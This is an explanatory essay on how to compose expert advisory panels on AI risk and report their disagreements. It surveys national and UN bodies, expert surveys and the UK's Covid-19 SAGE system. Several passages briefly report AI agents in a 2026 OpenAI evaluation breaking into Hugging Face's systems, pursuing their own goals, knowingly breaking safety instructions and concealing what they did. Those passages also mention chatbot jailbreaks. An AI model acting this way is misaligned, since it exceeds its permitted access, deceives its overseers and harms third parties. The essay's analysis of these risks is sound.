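# Composing expert advisory panels on AI risk: which research fields to include and how to report their disagreements

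## What expert panels on AI risk do, and which ones exist

An expert panel is a group that a government or international body convenes to tell it what researchers know about a question, with no power to decide policy. Panels on AI risk take up questions such as whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon, how many jobs automation will remove, and whether people can keep control of software that acts on its own. Governments began setting up national AI councils around 2019. By late 2026, the United Nations had a scientific panel of 40 members, the separate International AI Safety Reports had drawn on more than 100 experts, and national governments were still adding groups. *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI* (Kervin, 2026) describes a council that Canada's prime minister had just assembled from researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders.

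### Assessing, advising, and the jobs next door

An assessment panel reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations. For example, the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks, without endorsing any particular policy. Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and he and a writing team of more than 30 people have full discretion over the text. The report's "Expert Advisory Panel" does not write the report, so its name can mislead newcomers. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who comment on a draft, as do senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers then decide which comments to take.

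A policy advisory panel recommends what a government should do. In January 2025, for example, the US National AI Advisory Committee voted for a list of ten priorities to give the new president, FedScoop reported. Governments do not have to act on such recommendations. Benjamin Rosman, who chairs South Africa's AI policy panel, has said that his government is free to ignore the panel's advice, according to Head Topics' *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*.

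Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that an assessment should address the issues policymakers face but should not prescribe actions, because prescribing reduces its scientific credibility and entangles it in global politics. Avoiding recommendations is hard, though. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" analysis in its *FAQ*. Yet in the press release for the panel's first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu said that existing safeguards need adapting and new ones need developing, which is a mild recommendation.

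Three other kinds of body do work closely related to a panel's. One is a regulator, which makes rules and can act against those who break them. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and a scientific panel advises it. The Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that the panel first met in person on 23 November 2026.

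A technical institute tests AI models itself, whereas a panel mostly reads results that others have produced. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which began in 2023 with £100 million of public money, was an early example of such an institute. It argued that a neutral third party has to develop the tests, since otherwise AI companies would be marking their own homework (Computer Weekly, *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*). Panels depend on these institutes more than their separate mandates suggest, because a panel that relies on published work has less to assess when an institute stops publishing. The US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*.

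Other bodies represent interested parties. A trade union's delegate speaks for the union's members and isn't expected to give a neutral account of labour economics. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposed that the UN separate representation from expert advice by setting up a second advisory council for civil society alongside the experts. The UN partly did so: its scientific panel presents an annual report to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, academics and civil society. National panels often mix the two roles. The British government's Responsible AI Advisory Panel includes two professors of AI and machine learning and the AI policy lead of the Trades Union Congress. Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* also lists the Local Government Association as a member in its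 own right, with a named person to represent it. Such a panel can tell ministers how interested parties are likely to receive a proposal, but its agreement is weaker evidence than an expert panel's that the proposal rests on sound research.

### The three research fields

Machine learning research studies how people build and train AI systems and what those systems can do. Machine learning is the method behind current AI, in which a program extracts patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the field train models, measure them on standard tasks and try to explain the results. The field also includes technical AI safety work, such as checking whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, looking for dangerous abilities before release, and building safeguards and monitoring. Some safety findings are hard for people outside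 the field to interpret. For instance, Bengio and colleagues report that models have more often been able to tell a test from real use, so a clean test result may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Security research studies how attackers misuse or break systems and how defenders respond. A machine learning researcher may be satisfied that a safeguard blocks nearly all harmful requests, while a security researcher wants to know what happens when someone spends a month looking for a request that gets through. Cybersecurity is the largest part of the field, and specialists in biological and chemical weapons ask similar questions about laboratories and pathogens. Awkwardly, much of Bengio and colleagues' evidence about real attackers using AI comes from security analyses by the AI companies themselves. The field also overlaps with machine learning, because both study how to trick a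 model into ignoring its safeguards.

Social science covers economics, political science, sociology, psychology and related study of how people and institutions use and respond to AI. A government can learn little about harm from a model's abilities without knowing who uses the model and what for. According to the 2026 AI Safety Report, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses them, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Questions about jobs, persuasion and people's reliance on AI for their own decisions belong largely to social science, but the data are often limited. Rosman, for example, expects South Africa to lose many jobs but says there is too little evidence for the country's AI policy to address the issue fully.

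AI ethics doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. It concerns what AI systems and the people who make them ought to do, which is a question for philosophy and law, but part of it is empirical. For example, measuring whether a hiring program treats women and men differently is machine learning research if the researcher examines the program, and social science if the researcher examines the employers who use it. There is no official list of the fields, and the UN scientific panel groups its members differently, into core technical AI; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and AI policy, ethics and impact. This grouping separates safety from core technical work and has no heading for security.

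An incident in 2026 shows why it matters which fields a panel includes. That summer, during an OpenAI evaluation, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN scientific panel drew two lessons in a brief released that September. The immediate lesson, a finding for security research, was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The graver one, for machine learning research, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The brief also raised the possibility that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, and how institutions would cope with that is a social science question. A panel made up only of security specialists might well have stopped at the first lesson.

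### From national councils to a UN panel

Britain's AI Council, whose members the government announced in 2019, had the job of promoting the adoption and ethical use of AI, and its membership suited that job. ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* lists 22 people, including the chief technology officer of the online grocer Ocado, a Mastercard executive and a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. One member's listed title mentions cybersecurity, but none mentions economics, psychology or any other social science. In the United States, Congress provided for the National AI Advisory Committee in a 2020 act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the committee was established in April 2022 with a wide brief, from American competitiveness and the workforce to accountability and legal rights.

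The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 turned official attention to the most advanced systems. On 7 September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce named an advisory board that included Bengio, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. Two days later the older advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation closed. The UK government's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* page lists two legal academics and a director of the charity Citizens Advice among its members in 2022. The two events may be unrelated, but together they suggest how far the government's interest had moved towards security.

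In November 2023 the UK hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Under principles published by the UK government (2024), the report's writers should state where and why experts disagree, and they may note dissent. Ireland's representative dissented in the interim version of May 2024, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative". Pouget and colleagues thought the interim version a considerable achievement for the time available but listed its limits: it covered only the risks of advanced general-purpose systems, it involved a few dozen mostly high-income countries, and the UK alone had set its procedures. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

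The UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary policy panel, in 2023. In 2024 that body proposed a permanent scientific panel and a global forum for governments. Pouget and colleagues used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model for any such panel. At the IPCC, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each report line by line. The process takes five to seven years, but governments that have agreed to every line find it harder to disown the findings. Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN could lose this political backing.

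The General Assembly largely chose the scientist-led version. It created both the panel and the Global Dialogue by resolution in August 2025, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members from an open call for candidates. The UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. The panel elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, so Bengio now helps lead both of the main international assessments. To limit the overlap, the 2026 AI Safety Report dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition had covered. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety. A panel with that remit needs a much wider range of experts than one that studies only the dangers of frontier AI.

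Government support for expert panels has fluctuated. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice of July 2025 lists a US Department of Commerce lawyer on the report's advisory panel, but the list in the 2026 edition names 29 countries and omits the United States. US science agencies lost 150 advisory committees in 2025, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists count reported in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The National AI Advisory Committee still exists in law, but in mid-2025 its page on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, showed no scheduled meetings. Interest in Washington has since revived through other groups. President Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, and CNA, in *Trump's AI task force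 met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, describes a separate group of advisers whose vice chair is the Defense Department's technology lead.

| Body | Who created it | Members, and who appoints them | What it produces | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation advisory board | UK government | Eight in April 2022; the government | Advice on data and AI | Closed 9 September 2023 |
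| National AI Advisory Committee | US Congress, by an act of 2020 | Leaders from universities, non-profits and companies; Department of Commerce | Policy recommendations to the president | Exists in law; activity unclear since 2025 |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | US president; re-established January 2025 | Two White House co-chairs, with members from outside government; the president | Policy advice | Active; preparing a report on AI risks |
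| High-level Advisory Body on AI | UN Secretary-General, 2023 | Temporary expert group; the Secretary-General | *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) | Finished in 2024 |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | Chair and over 30 writers, plus an advisory panel that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated | Assessments, with no recommendations | Latest edition February 2026 |
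| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | 40; the General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Annual assessments and thematic briefs | Active; next annual report due for May 2027 |
| AI Act Scientific Panel | European Union, in the AI Act | Independent experts; European Commission | Advice on enforcing the act | Active; met 23 November 2026 |
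| Responsible AI Advisory Panel | UK Government Digital Service | Chair and 14 external members; the government | Advice to ministers and officials | First met 2 March 2026 |
| National AI council | Canada's prime minister, October 2026 | Researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders; the prime minister | Policy advice | New |

### What a convener has to decide

Anyone who sets up an expert panel on AI risk has to decide who should sit on it, and whether machine learning, security and social science should each have reserved seats or their own groups, or whether one mixed group would work better. Once the members have reached their views, someone has to decide how to report their disagreements to a reader who wants a short answer.

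Pandemic advice is a useful comparison because governments had to act on it during Covid-19. The UK relied on its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government in a crisis, and a public inquiry has since examined how that advice worked. No panel on AI risk has yet been through a similar inquiry.

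## Working out which fields a question needs

No single field can answer "how dangerous is AI?", because it combines several smaller questions that need different evidence. The first step in composing a panel is to separate them. For the economy, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates how capable AI systems will become, how such systems would affect growth and jobs, and what governments should do in response. Computer scientists who test AI systems and researchers who collect forecasts of AI progress study the capabilities, while economists study the effects. The policy question depends on the other two, and an assessment panel would not address it.

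Splitting a question also shows what people disagree about. Two economists may both forecast modest growth, one because she expects AI progress to stall and the other because he expects firms to be slow to use very capable systems. To tell such people apart, Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then asked respondents how likely each scenario was and what the economy would do if it happened. Similarly, a panel's machine learning researchers can describe an ability that models might have in 2030, and its economists can say what would follow from it without having to guess what models will be able to do.

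### An example: attacks on a hospital network

Suppose a health ministry asks a panel whether AI could help attackers disrupt a hospital's computer network. Machine learning researchers can find out what models do in tests. They might build a copy of a hospital network with known weaknesses, have a model attack it many times, and record how far it gets and how much human help it needs. They can also check whether the model's safeguards make it refuse. But a test network may have nobody defending it, and the results don't show whether anyone would want to attack a real one.

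Security researchers know that attackers need a way in, such as a stolen password, and then have to move between machines unnoticed until they reach something the hospital can't do without. A model that guesses passwords changes little if stolen ones are already cheap, but a model that can find its way round an unfamiliar network removes a real obstacle if few criminals can do so themselves. Security researchers also know what defenders stop, for instance by keeping infusion pumps on a separate network or storing backups offline. Specialists in product safety can miss all this. The US already had a framework for managing the risks of medical devices, yet the regulator had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated in 2022, as Qi, Huang and colleagues point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and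 Security* (2024).

Social scientists study the people on both sides of an attack. An economist can ask whether criminals expect hospitals to pay ransoms, and a political scientist can ask whether a hostile state would risk retaliation. Researchers who study organisations can look at whether a hospital with no security staff installs the updates it receives, and how long nurses can work from paper records. An attack also does more harm in a town with one hospital, where patients can't easily go elsewhere. Estimating the medical harm requires clinicians, who belong to none of the three fields, so a panel without clinicians would have to consult some.

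A hypothetical example shows why the answers have to be combined. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack a hospital in a year and 1% of them cause serious disruption, so two hospitals are disrupted. If AI doubles each group's chance of success, the total rises to four. If AI instead makes attacks easy enough for 800 more groups to try, with the same chance of success, the total rises to ten. A panel that looked only at test results would miss this second effect. The new groups would probably be less skilled than the existing ones, though, so 1% may be too high for them, and estimating their success rate takes both a security researcher and someone who studies criminals.

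A coverage table sets questions against fields, so that a convener can see whether the panel has someone competent to answer each question. For the hospital example it might look like this:

| Question | Machine learning research | Security research | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model break into a copy of a hospital network? | Leads | Helps make the test realistic | Not needed |
| Would the attack get past a real hospital's defences? | Contributes | Leads | Contributes: do staff follow procedures? |
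| Who would try, and how often? | Not needed | Contributes: what are known groups doing? | Leads |
| How would the hospital cope, and who would come to harm? | Not needed | Contributes: how long does recovery take? | Leads, with clinicians |

### What each field counts as evidence

Machine learning researchers put the most trust in measurements that other people can repeat on the same model and the same tasks. Much of their safety work tries to reduce the average harm a system does over the inputs people are likely to send. As Qi and colleagues describe it, developers collect a large set of harmful requests and train the model until it rarely complies with them. Security researchers instead try to reduce the greatest harm that any input from an attacker could cause. The difference matters because if users trigger a fault by accident once in a million times, an attacker who has learned how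 to trigger it may be able to do so every time.

The two fields can therefore draw different conclusions from the same result. Researchers often manage to "jailbreak" a chatbot by wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. Critics reply that the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken model gives are naive and impractical, so the danger is small. Qi and colleagues explain that security researchers see the broken safeguard itself as the failure, and study it now to prepare for models that know more. In security research, a single successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence.

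Someone preoccupied with determined attackers may dismiss a cheap measure because such attackers can get round it, even though it would prevent many accidents. People who think mainly about accidents may overlook attackers altogether. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of AI. Machine learning researchers can also assume that a system that does well in tests will do as well in practice. Karger and colleagues warned their respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay the use of such a system.

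Social scientists can rarely run a controlled experiment on a hospital system or a labour market, so they look for useful comparisons in records and surveys, and the results can be hard to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 US study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. Such data also arrive late. A count of last year's attacks on hospitals reflects what last year's models could do, and a social scientist who relies on it may conclude that nothing has changed because it doesn't yet show recent changes.

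### Whether safety and security are one problem or two

In many industries, safety means preventing accidents and security means stopping people who intend harm. Airlines maintain aircraft for safety and screen passengers for security, and the two jobs need different specialists. The boundary is less settled in AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, concentrated on accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field. Some safety researchers have since counted attacks as part of their subject, while some security specialists regard safety as part of theirs. American funders have kept the two apart. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries, which the defence research agency DARPA funded separately.

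Qi and colleagues leave the definitions open but want everyone who manages AI risk to name both aims explicitly. Otherwise, an academic may use "AI safety" to cover threats from attackers when the policymaker listening does not. International panels have an added difficulty because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both ideas.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw a firmer line based on intent, so that safety covers unintended harm and security covers deliberate attack. They compare AI to sending a message. A checksum, which is a number calculated from the message, can show whether noise on the line has corrupted it. But an attacker who alters the message can recalculate the checksum, so stopping the attacker takes a code that depends on a secret key. On this view, the 2025 International AI Safety Report used "safety" too broadly when it included malicious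 use. Lin and colleagues still want the two communities to work together, because a security breach can cause an accident and a badly designed model is easier to attack. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) also defines safety and security separately but treats them as complementary parts of one system for managing risk.

Intent distinguishes safety failures from security failures well unless the attacker is an AI system. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, no person had set out to attack the company, so the break-in was a safety failure by Lin and colleagues' definition. But Hugging Face's defenders still needed security skills to deal with the intruder. A panel doesn't have to settle the terminology if its members include both people who study how models go wrong on their own and people who study attackers. The greater danger is that the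 panel's remit says only "AI safety" and the convener takes the phrase in its narrower sense.

### Research communities that seldom work together

The people who study AI safety and AI ethics mostly work apart, although conveners often treat these as one subject too. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who writes papers with whom. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Chains of up to five co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with an expected 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels had been random.

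Some of Roytburg and Miller's other findings are weaker than they sound. They stress that a few people hold the safety and ethics communities together, but this dependence is mostly a feature of the whole network. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers, and the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled at random. About half of the authors (51%) had also used terms from both keyword lists, so the gap looks narrower than 83.1% suggests. The study leaves out journals, where many social scientists publish, and it measures only co-authorship, so it misses researchers who read and cite each other but never write a paper together.

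The separation has intellectual causes as well as social ones. Safety researchers typically test a model for catastrophic failures, while ethics researchers audit how a system treats different groups once it is in use. According to Roytburg and Miller, some ethics researchers think worry about remote catastrophes draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Engineers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller believe the split has spread into official advice, and they accuse the 2025 International AI Safety Report of largely neglecting bias and fairness. That seems overstated, since only the 2026 edition dropped the topic of bias. For the hospital, an ethics researcher might ask whether a security program wrongly locks out agency nurses more often than permanent staff, which a safety researcher would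 probably never test.

### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, thinks governments make a mistake when they start with people who build AI in looking for an expert on its risks, as they often do. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), he observes that most AI researchers specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, and have never studied safety. He compares them to an expert on cement, who doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. He adds that people whose careers depend on AI have a motive to play down its dangers.

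The argument is sound within limits, but Yampolskiy uses it mainly to discount sceptics, and he is a partisan who likens his opponents to climate change deniers. He also compares AI safety to cancer, where people listen to oncologists and ignore lawyers and business executives. However, oncologists can check their judgement against the outcomes of thousands of patients. Nobody has a similar record for catastrophes caused by advanced AI, so specialists haven't had the same chance to find out when they are wrong. Sceptics in turn complain that AI safety researchers don't write code, an objection Yampolskiy rejects.

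In February 2025, Severin Field published *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey in which he tested part of the argument. The 111 respondents had graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Most of the people Field invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

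Many of them knew little about safety research. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) 23% knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning methods, so the sceptics' complaint has some basis.

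The answers fell into two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Even so, 77% of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks.

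In Field's survey, people who knew AI safety concepts were more worried about AI, but the link was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of –0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Field also asked respondents to read one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read more.

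The sample is also too small for us to conclude much about safety researchers. Field got replies from about 10% of the people he emailed, and people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field also belonged to. Allowing for rounding, their average scores are all whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. The survey had no separate group for security researchers or social scientists, so we can't tell from it how either would have answered.

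People who build AI can reasonably reply to Yampolskiy that outsiders misjudge what models can do, and some evidence supports them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys, which ask experts and members of the public to predict the course of AI. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on a set of very hard mathematics problems by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts also thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by then, compared with the public's 10%.

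But the public isn't a fair stand-in for the social scientists a panel would appoint. Economists who study AI don't appear to be dismissing it. Karger and colleagues found that economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and even the study's moderate scenario has AI doing almost any freelance programming job that would take a skilled person five days.

It makes more sense to ask who is an expert on each part of the question. In the hospital example, the person who trained the model is the best judge of whether a test result reflects its real abilities, but has no special insight into whether a gang would prefer to attack a school. A security researcher may know the gang well and still be a year out of date on models. Yampolskiy's argument is a good reason not to let machine learning researchers answer every question on a panel, but it doesn't justify leaving them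 out.

### How far disagreement follows field lines

The best recent surveys suggest that a convener wouldn't get the full range of views about AI by appointing one person from each field. Among the 339 experts on their panel, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy were "small and rarely statistically significant". But individuals disagreed widely. When asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

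Karger and colleagues reached a similar result with 69 economists and 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations. The difference between the groups was small compared with the disagreement within each. Disagreement about the long-run economy was mostly over what very capable AI would do, and less over how quickly it would arrive. The fields did diverge in their forecasts under rapid AI progress, where the median economist predicted annual growth of 3.5% by the late 2040s and the median AI expert predicted 5.3%. These figures call for some caution because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey.

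*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives more weight to field. It claims that published growth forecasts diverge largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, while economists typically don't. Both accounts could be right if the people who publish striking forecasts hold stronger views than the colleagues who answer surveys. Still, a survey that asks both groups the same question is better evidence about the fields as a whole.

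Machine learning researchers are divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sorts experts by what they believe instead of by discipline. One camp expects AGI by the early 2030s from building larger versions of current systems. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning machine learning researcher, is a leading voice in a rival camp. "Economic skeptics" may accept that AGI is coming but doubt that it will transform the economy quickly. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that also found a split within AI research. Respondents estimated the probability that machines far beyond human ability would exist within 30 years of human-level ones. The median answer was 90% in a group of AGI researchers and 50% among highly cited AI authors.

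Experts' answers differ by field more clearly on some subjects than on others. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) covers forecasts about computers that have experiences. On one question about timing, the median answer was 50% among experts in AI research and policy and 35% among experts in philosophy, science and social science. That difference makes sense because whether a computer could feel anything is partly a philosophical question that better tests of what models can do won't settle.

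None of these surveys reports security researchers as a separate group. Neither does a larger study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sorts its participants' expertise mainly by type of risk, such as governance failure. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether security researchers see AI risk differently from machine learning researchers. The reason to include them is their knowledge of attackers and defences, and it applies equally if their forecasts match everyone else's.

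Reserving a panel seat for someone from a named field is therefore a good way to bring in a kind of evidence, but a poor way to bring in a range of opinion. The person in the seat may not know what their colleagues think. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, the experts in AI research and policy also guessed the median answer of their own group. Their average guess was 32%, but the actual median was 50%.

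## One mixed panel or separate groups for each field

After choosing which fields to include, a convener has to decide whether their members should work together. The simplest design is a mixed panel, in which people from every field discuss everything and nobody represents a field. The convener can also reserve seats on that panel for each field. A more elaborate design gives each field its own group, which reports to a central panel. Alternatively, each field can have a separate panel that reports directly to the minister.

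### How a finding reaches the minister, or doesn't

Suppose a security researcher studies hospitals hit by cyberattacks and finds that a third couldn't restore patient records from backups. The health minister should hear this, because officials may be counting on backups to limit the harm.

On a mixed panel, the security researcher can present her finding to everyone at once. A colleague who had assumed that hospitals recover within days can question her and change his estimate the same afternoon. But without reserved seats, the panel may not include her or anyone with her expertise, and then nobody will notice what is missing. If she is the only security researcher among twelve members, the others can't easily judge whether her study is sound. A chair who works on machine learning may mistake the finding for a technical detail and give it half a sentence in the report or leave it out.

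Reserving a seat for each field ensures that the panel includes a security researcher, but she may not know about backups, since the field also covers cryptography, spying and the theft of AI models. The other members may defer to her on anything that sounds like security, so nobody corrects her when she strays outside her speciality. Two seats for each field would ease both problems but make the panel larger.

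With field groups, eight security researchers can go through the study together, ask whether the hospitals were typical and write a paper about it. The group's chair then presents a page of the paper to the central panel, which gives it a sentence in its own report. This process can easily drop qualifications, such as the fact that all the hospitals were small. Meanwhile, the machine learning group may have assumed that backups work and finished its own paper.

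Separate panels let people who understand a finding report it in full, but officials then have to combine it with findings from other fields. Suppose the ministry expects two serious disruptions a year. The security panel reports that AI will double that number by making attacks more likely to succeed, and the social science panel reports that AI will double it by drawing in more criminals. If each panel counted only its own effect, the effects multiply and the ministry should expect eight disruptions. If each panel meant the total increase from all causes, it should expect four. Officials may be unable to tell from the reports which is right, though the two panels could have settled it in a short conversation.

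### How SAGE worked during Covid-19

The UK used specialist groups under a central panel. SAGE itself was mixed, and its participants varied with the subject of the meeting. The chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer, Sir Chris Whitty, chaired it together. The Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)* describes the main groups around it:

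| Group | Who sat on it | What it worked on | Whom it advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Epidemiologists, virologists, clinicians, behavioural scientists and data scientists | Bringing the scientific advice together | The cabinet and the emergency committee, COBR |
| SPI-M-O (modelling) | Mainly university experts in epidemiology and disease modelling | The spread of the virus and the effect of restrictions | SAGE |
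| SPI-B (behaviour) | Psychologists, anthropologists, historians and other behavioural specialists | How people would respond to the rules, and how to help them comply | SAGE |
| NERVTAG (respiratory viruses) | Clinicians, virologists, epidemiologists, and experts in animal health and statistics | The risks from new respiratory viruses | The health department, its usual client, while working closely with SAGE |

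The Government Office for Science, which runs SAGE's secretariat, described how information passed between the groups in its closing submission to the public inquiry. On 3 February 2020 SPI-M-O produced a statement on measures such as social distancing. SAGE discussed further modelling the next day and again on 13 February. By 25 February it had a package of measures to consider that, judging by experience abroad, might cut the number of people each patient infected to about one. The chairs of the subgroups attended SAGE, and some scientists belonged to several groups. Chris Bonell, for example, took part in both the modelling and behavioural groups. Vallance and Whitty often walked straight from a SAGE meeting into COBR, so a modeller's result could reach ministers quickly.

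The two-metre distancing rule shows the system working as intended, because the specialists' finding reached the published decision. SAGE's Environmental Modelling Group wrote a paper on how the virus spread in different settings and how to reduce the risk. SAGE endorsed it, and on 4 June 2020 recorded that standing one metre apart carried two to ten times the risk of standing two metres apart, with considerable uncertainty. Vallance passed this on. On 23 June the prime minister announced a reduction to one metre, and the government's review, published three days later, weighed the added risk against the "severe economic costs" of the longer distance.

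SAGE never weighed infections against lost business. The Government Office for Science argues that doing so would have been neither appropriate nor possible, because balancing such things is a job for elected politicians. Ministers therefore got their economic advice elsewhere. Officials from the Treasury and the prime minister's office attended SAGE as observers and could ask questions and explain what policymakers needed. The government published SAGE's papers but not the other advice it received, and the Government Office for Science thinks this probably led the public to overestimate how much science influenced the decisions.

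Keeping economics separate caused a problem at least once. In July 2020 the government announced Eat Out to Help Out, a discount scheme meant to bring customers back to restaurants. Nobody told SAGE or Vallance about it until ministers had decided. According to the Government Office for Science, they would have warned that mixing households indoors was likely to spread the virus, as scientific advice at the time already made very clear. Adding economists to SAGE might not have helped, because the government did not consult SAGE about the scheme, but having an epidemiologist work with the officials who designed it might have.

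Behavioural advice also went unused, though it was lost at a later stage. Members of SPI-B told the inquiry that the government often ignored their work on public messages. One of them, Lucy Yardley, said that communications "tended to go ahead with very little input from SPI-B". The prime minister's director of communications confirmed that his team preferred the research it used for political campaigns. Vallance had introduced two of the group's members to senior figures in Downing Street to get the advice used. The behavioural scientists had their own group and a way into SAGE, but nobody in Downing Street was obliged to listen to them. The Government Office for Science admits that at the time nobody really tried to tell SPI-B why the government wasn't following its advice.

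Susan Michie, a health psychologist at University College London, took part in both SAGE and SPI-B. In *Reflections on UK science–policy relationships in the light of Covid-19*, Michie (2024) argues that the UK did very poorly in the acute phase of the pandemic despite having extensive, high-quality evidence and advice. She says the relationship between scientists and policymakers was one of many reasons, and asks whether the model for translating advice worked as well as it could have. She also asks whether scientists should speak about matters outside their own field, given that they had worked with people from many disciplines. A psychologist who has spent a year listening to modellers may well see a flaw in a restriction that neither field would spot alone, but strictly dividing the work into field groups would discourage her from mentioning it.

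SAGE's advice fared better when ministers explained what they wanted. In early 2021 the government asked SAGE for the scientific basis of a gradual route out of lockdown. By then the data were also better. Scientists advised leaving about five weeks between steps to see how infections responded, and they kept the plan under review. SAGE's structure was much the same as in summer 2020, so it can't explain the whole difference.

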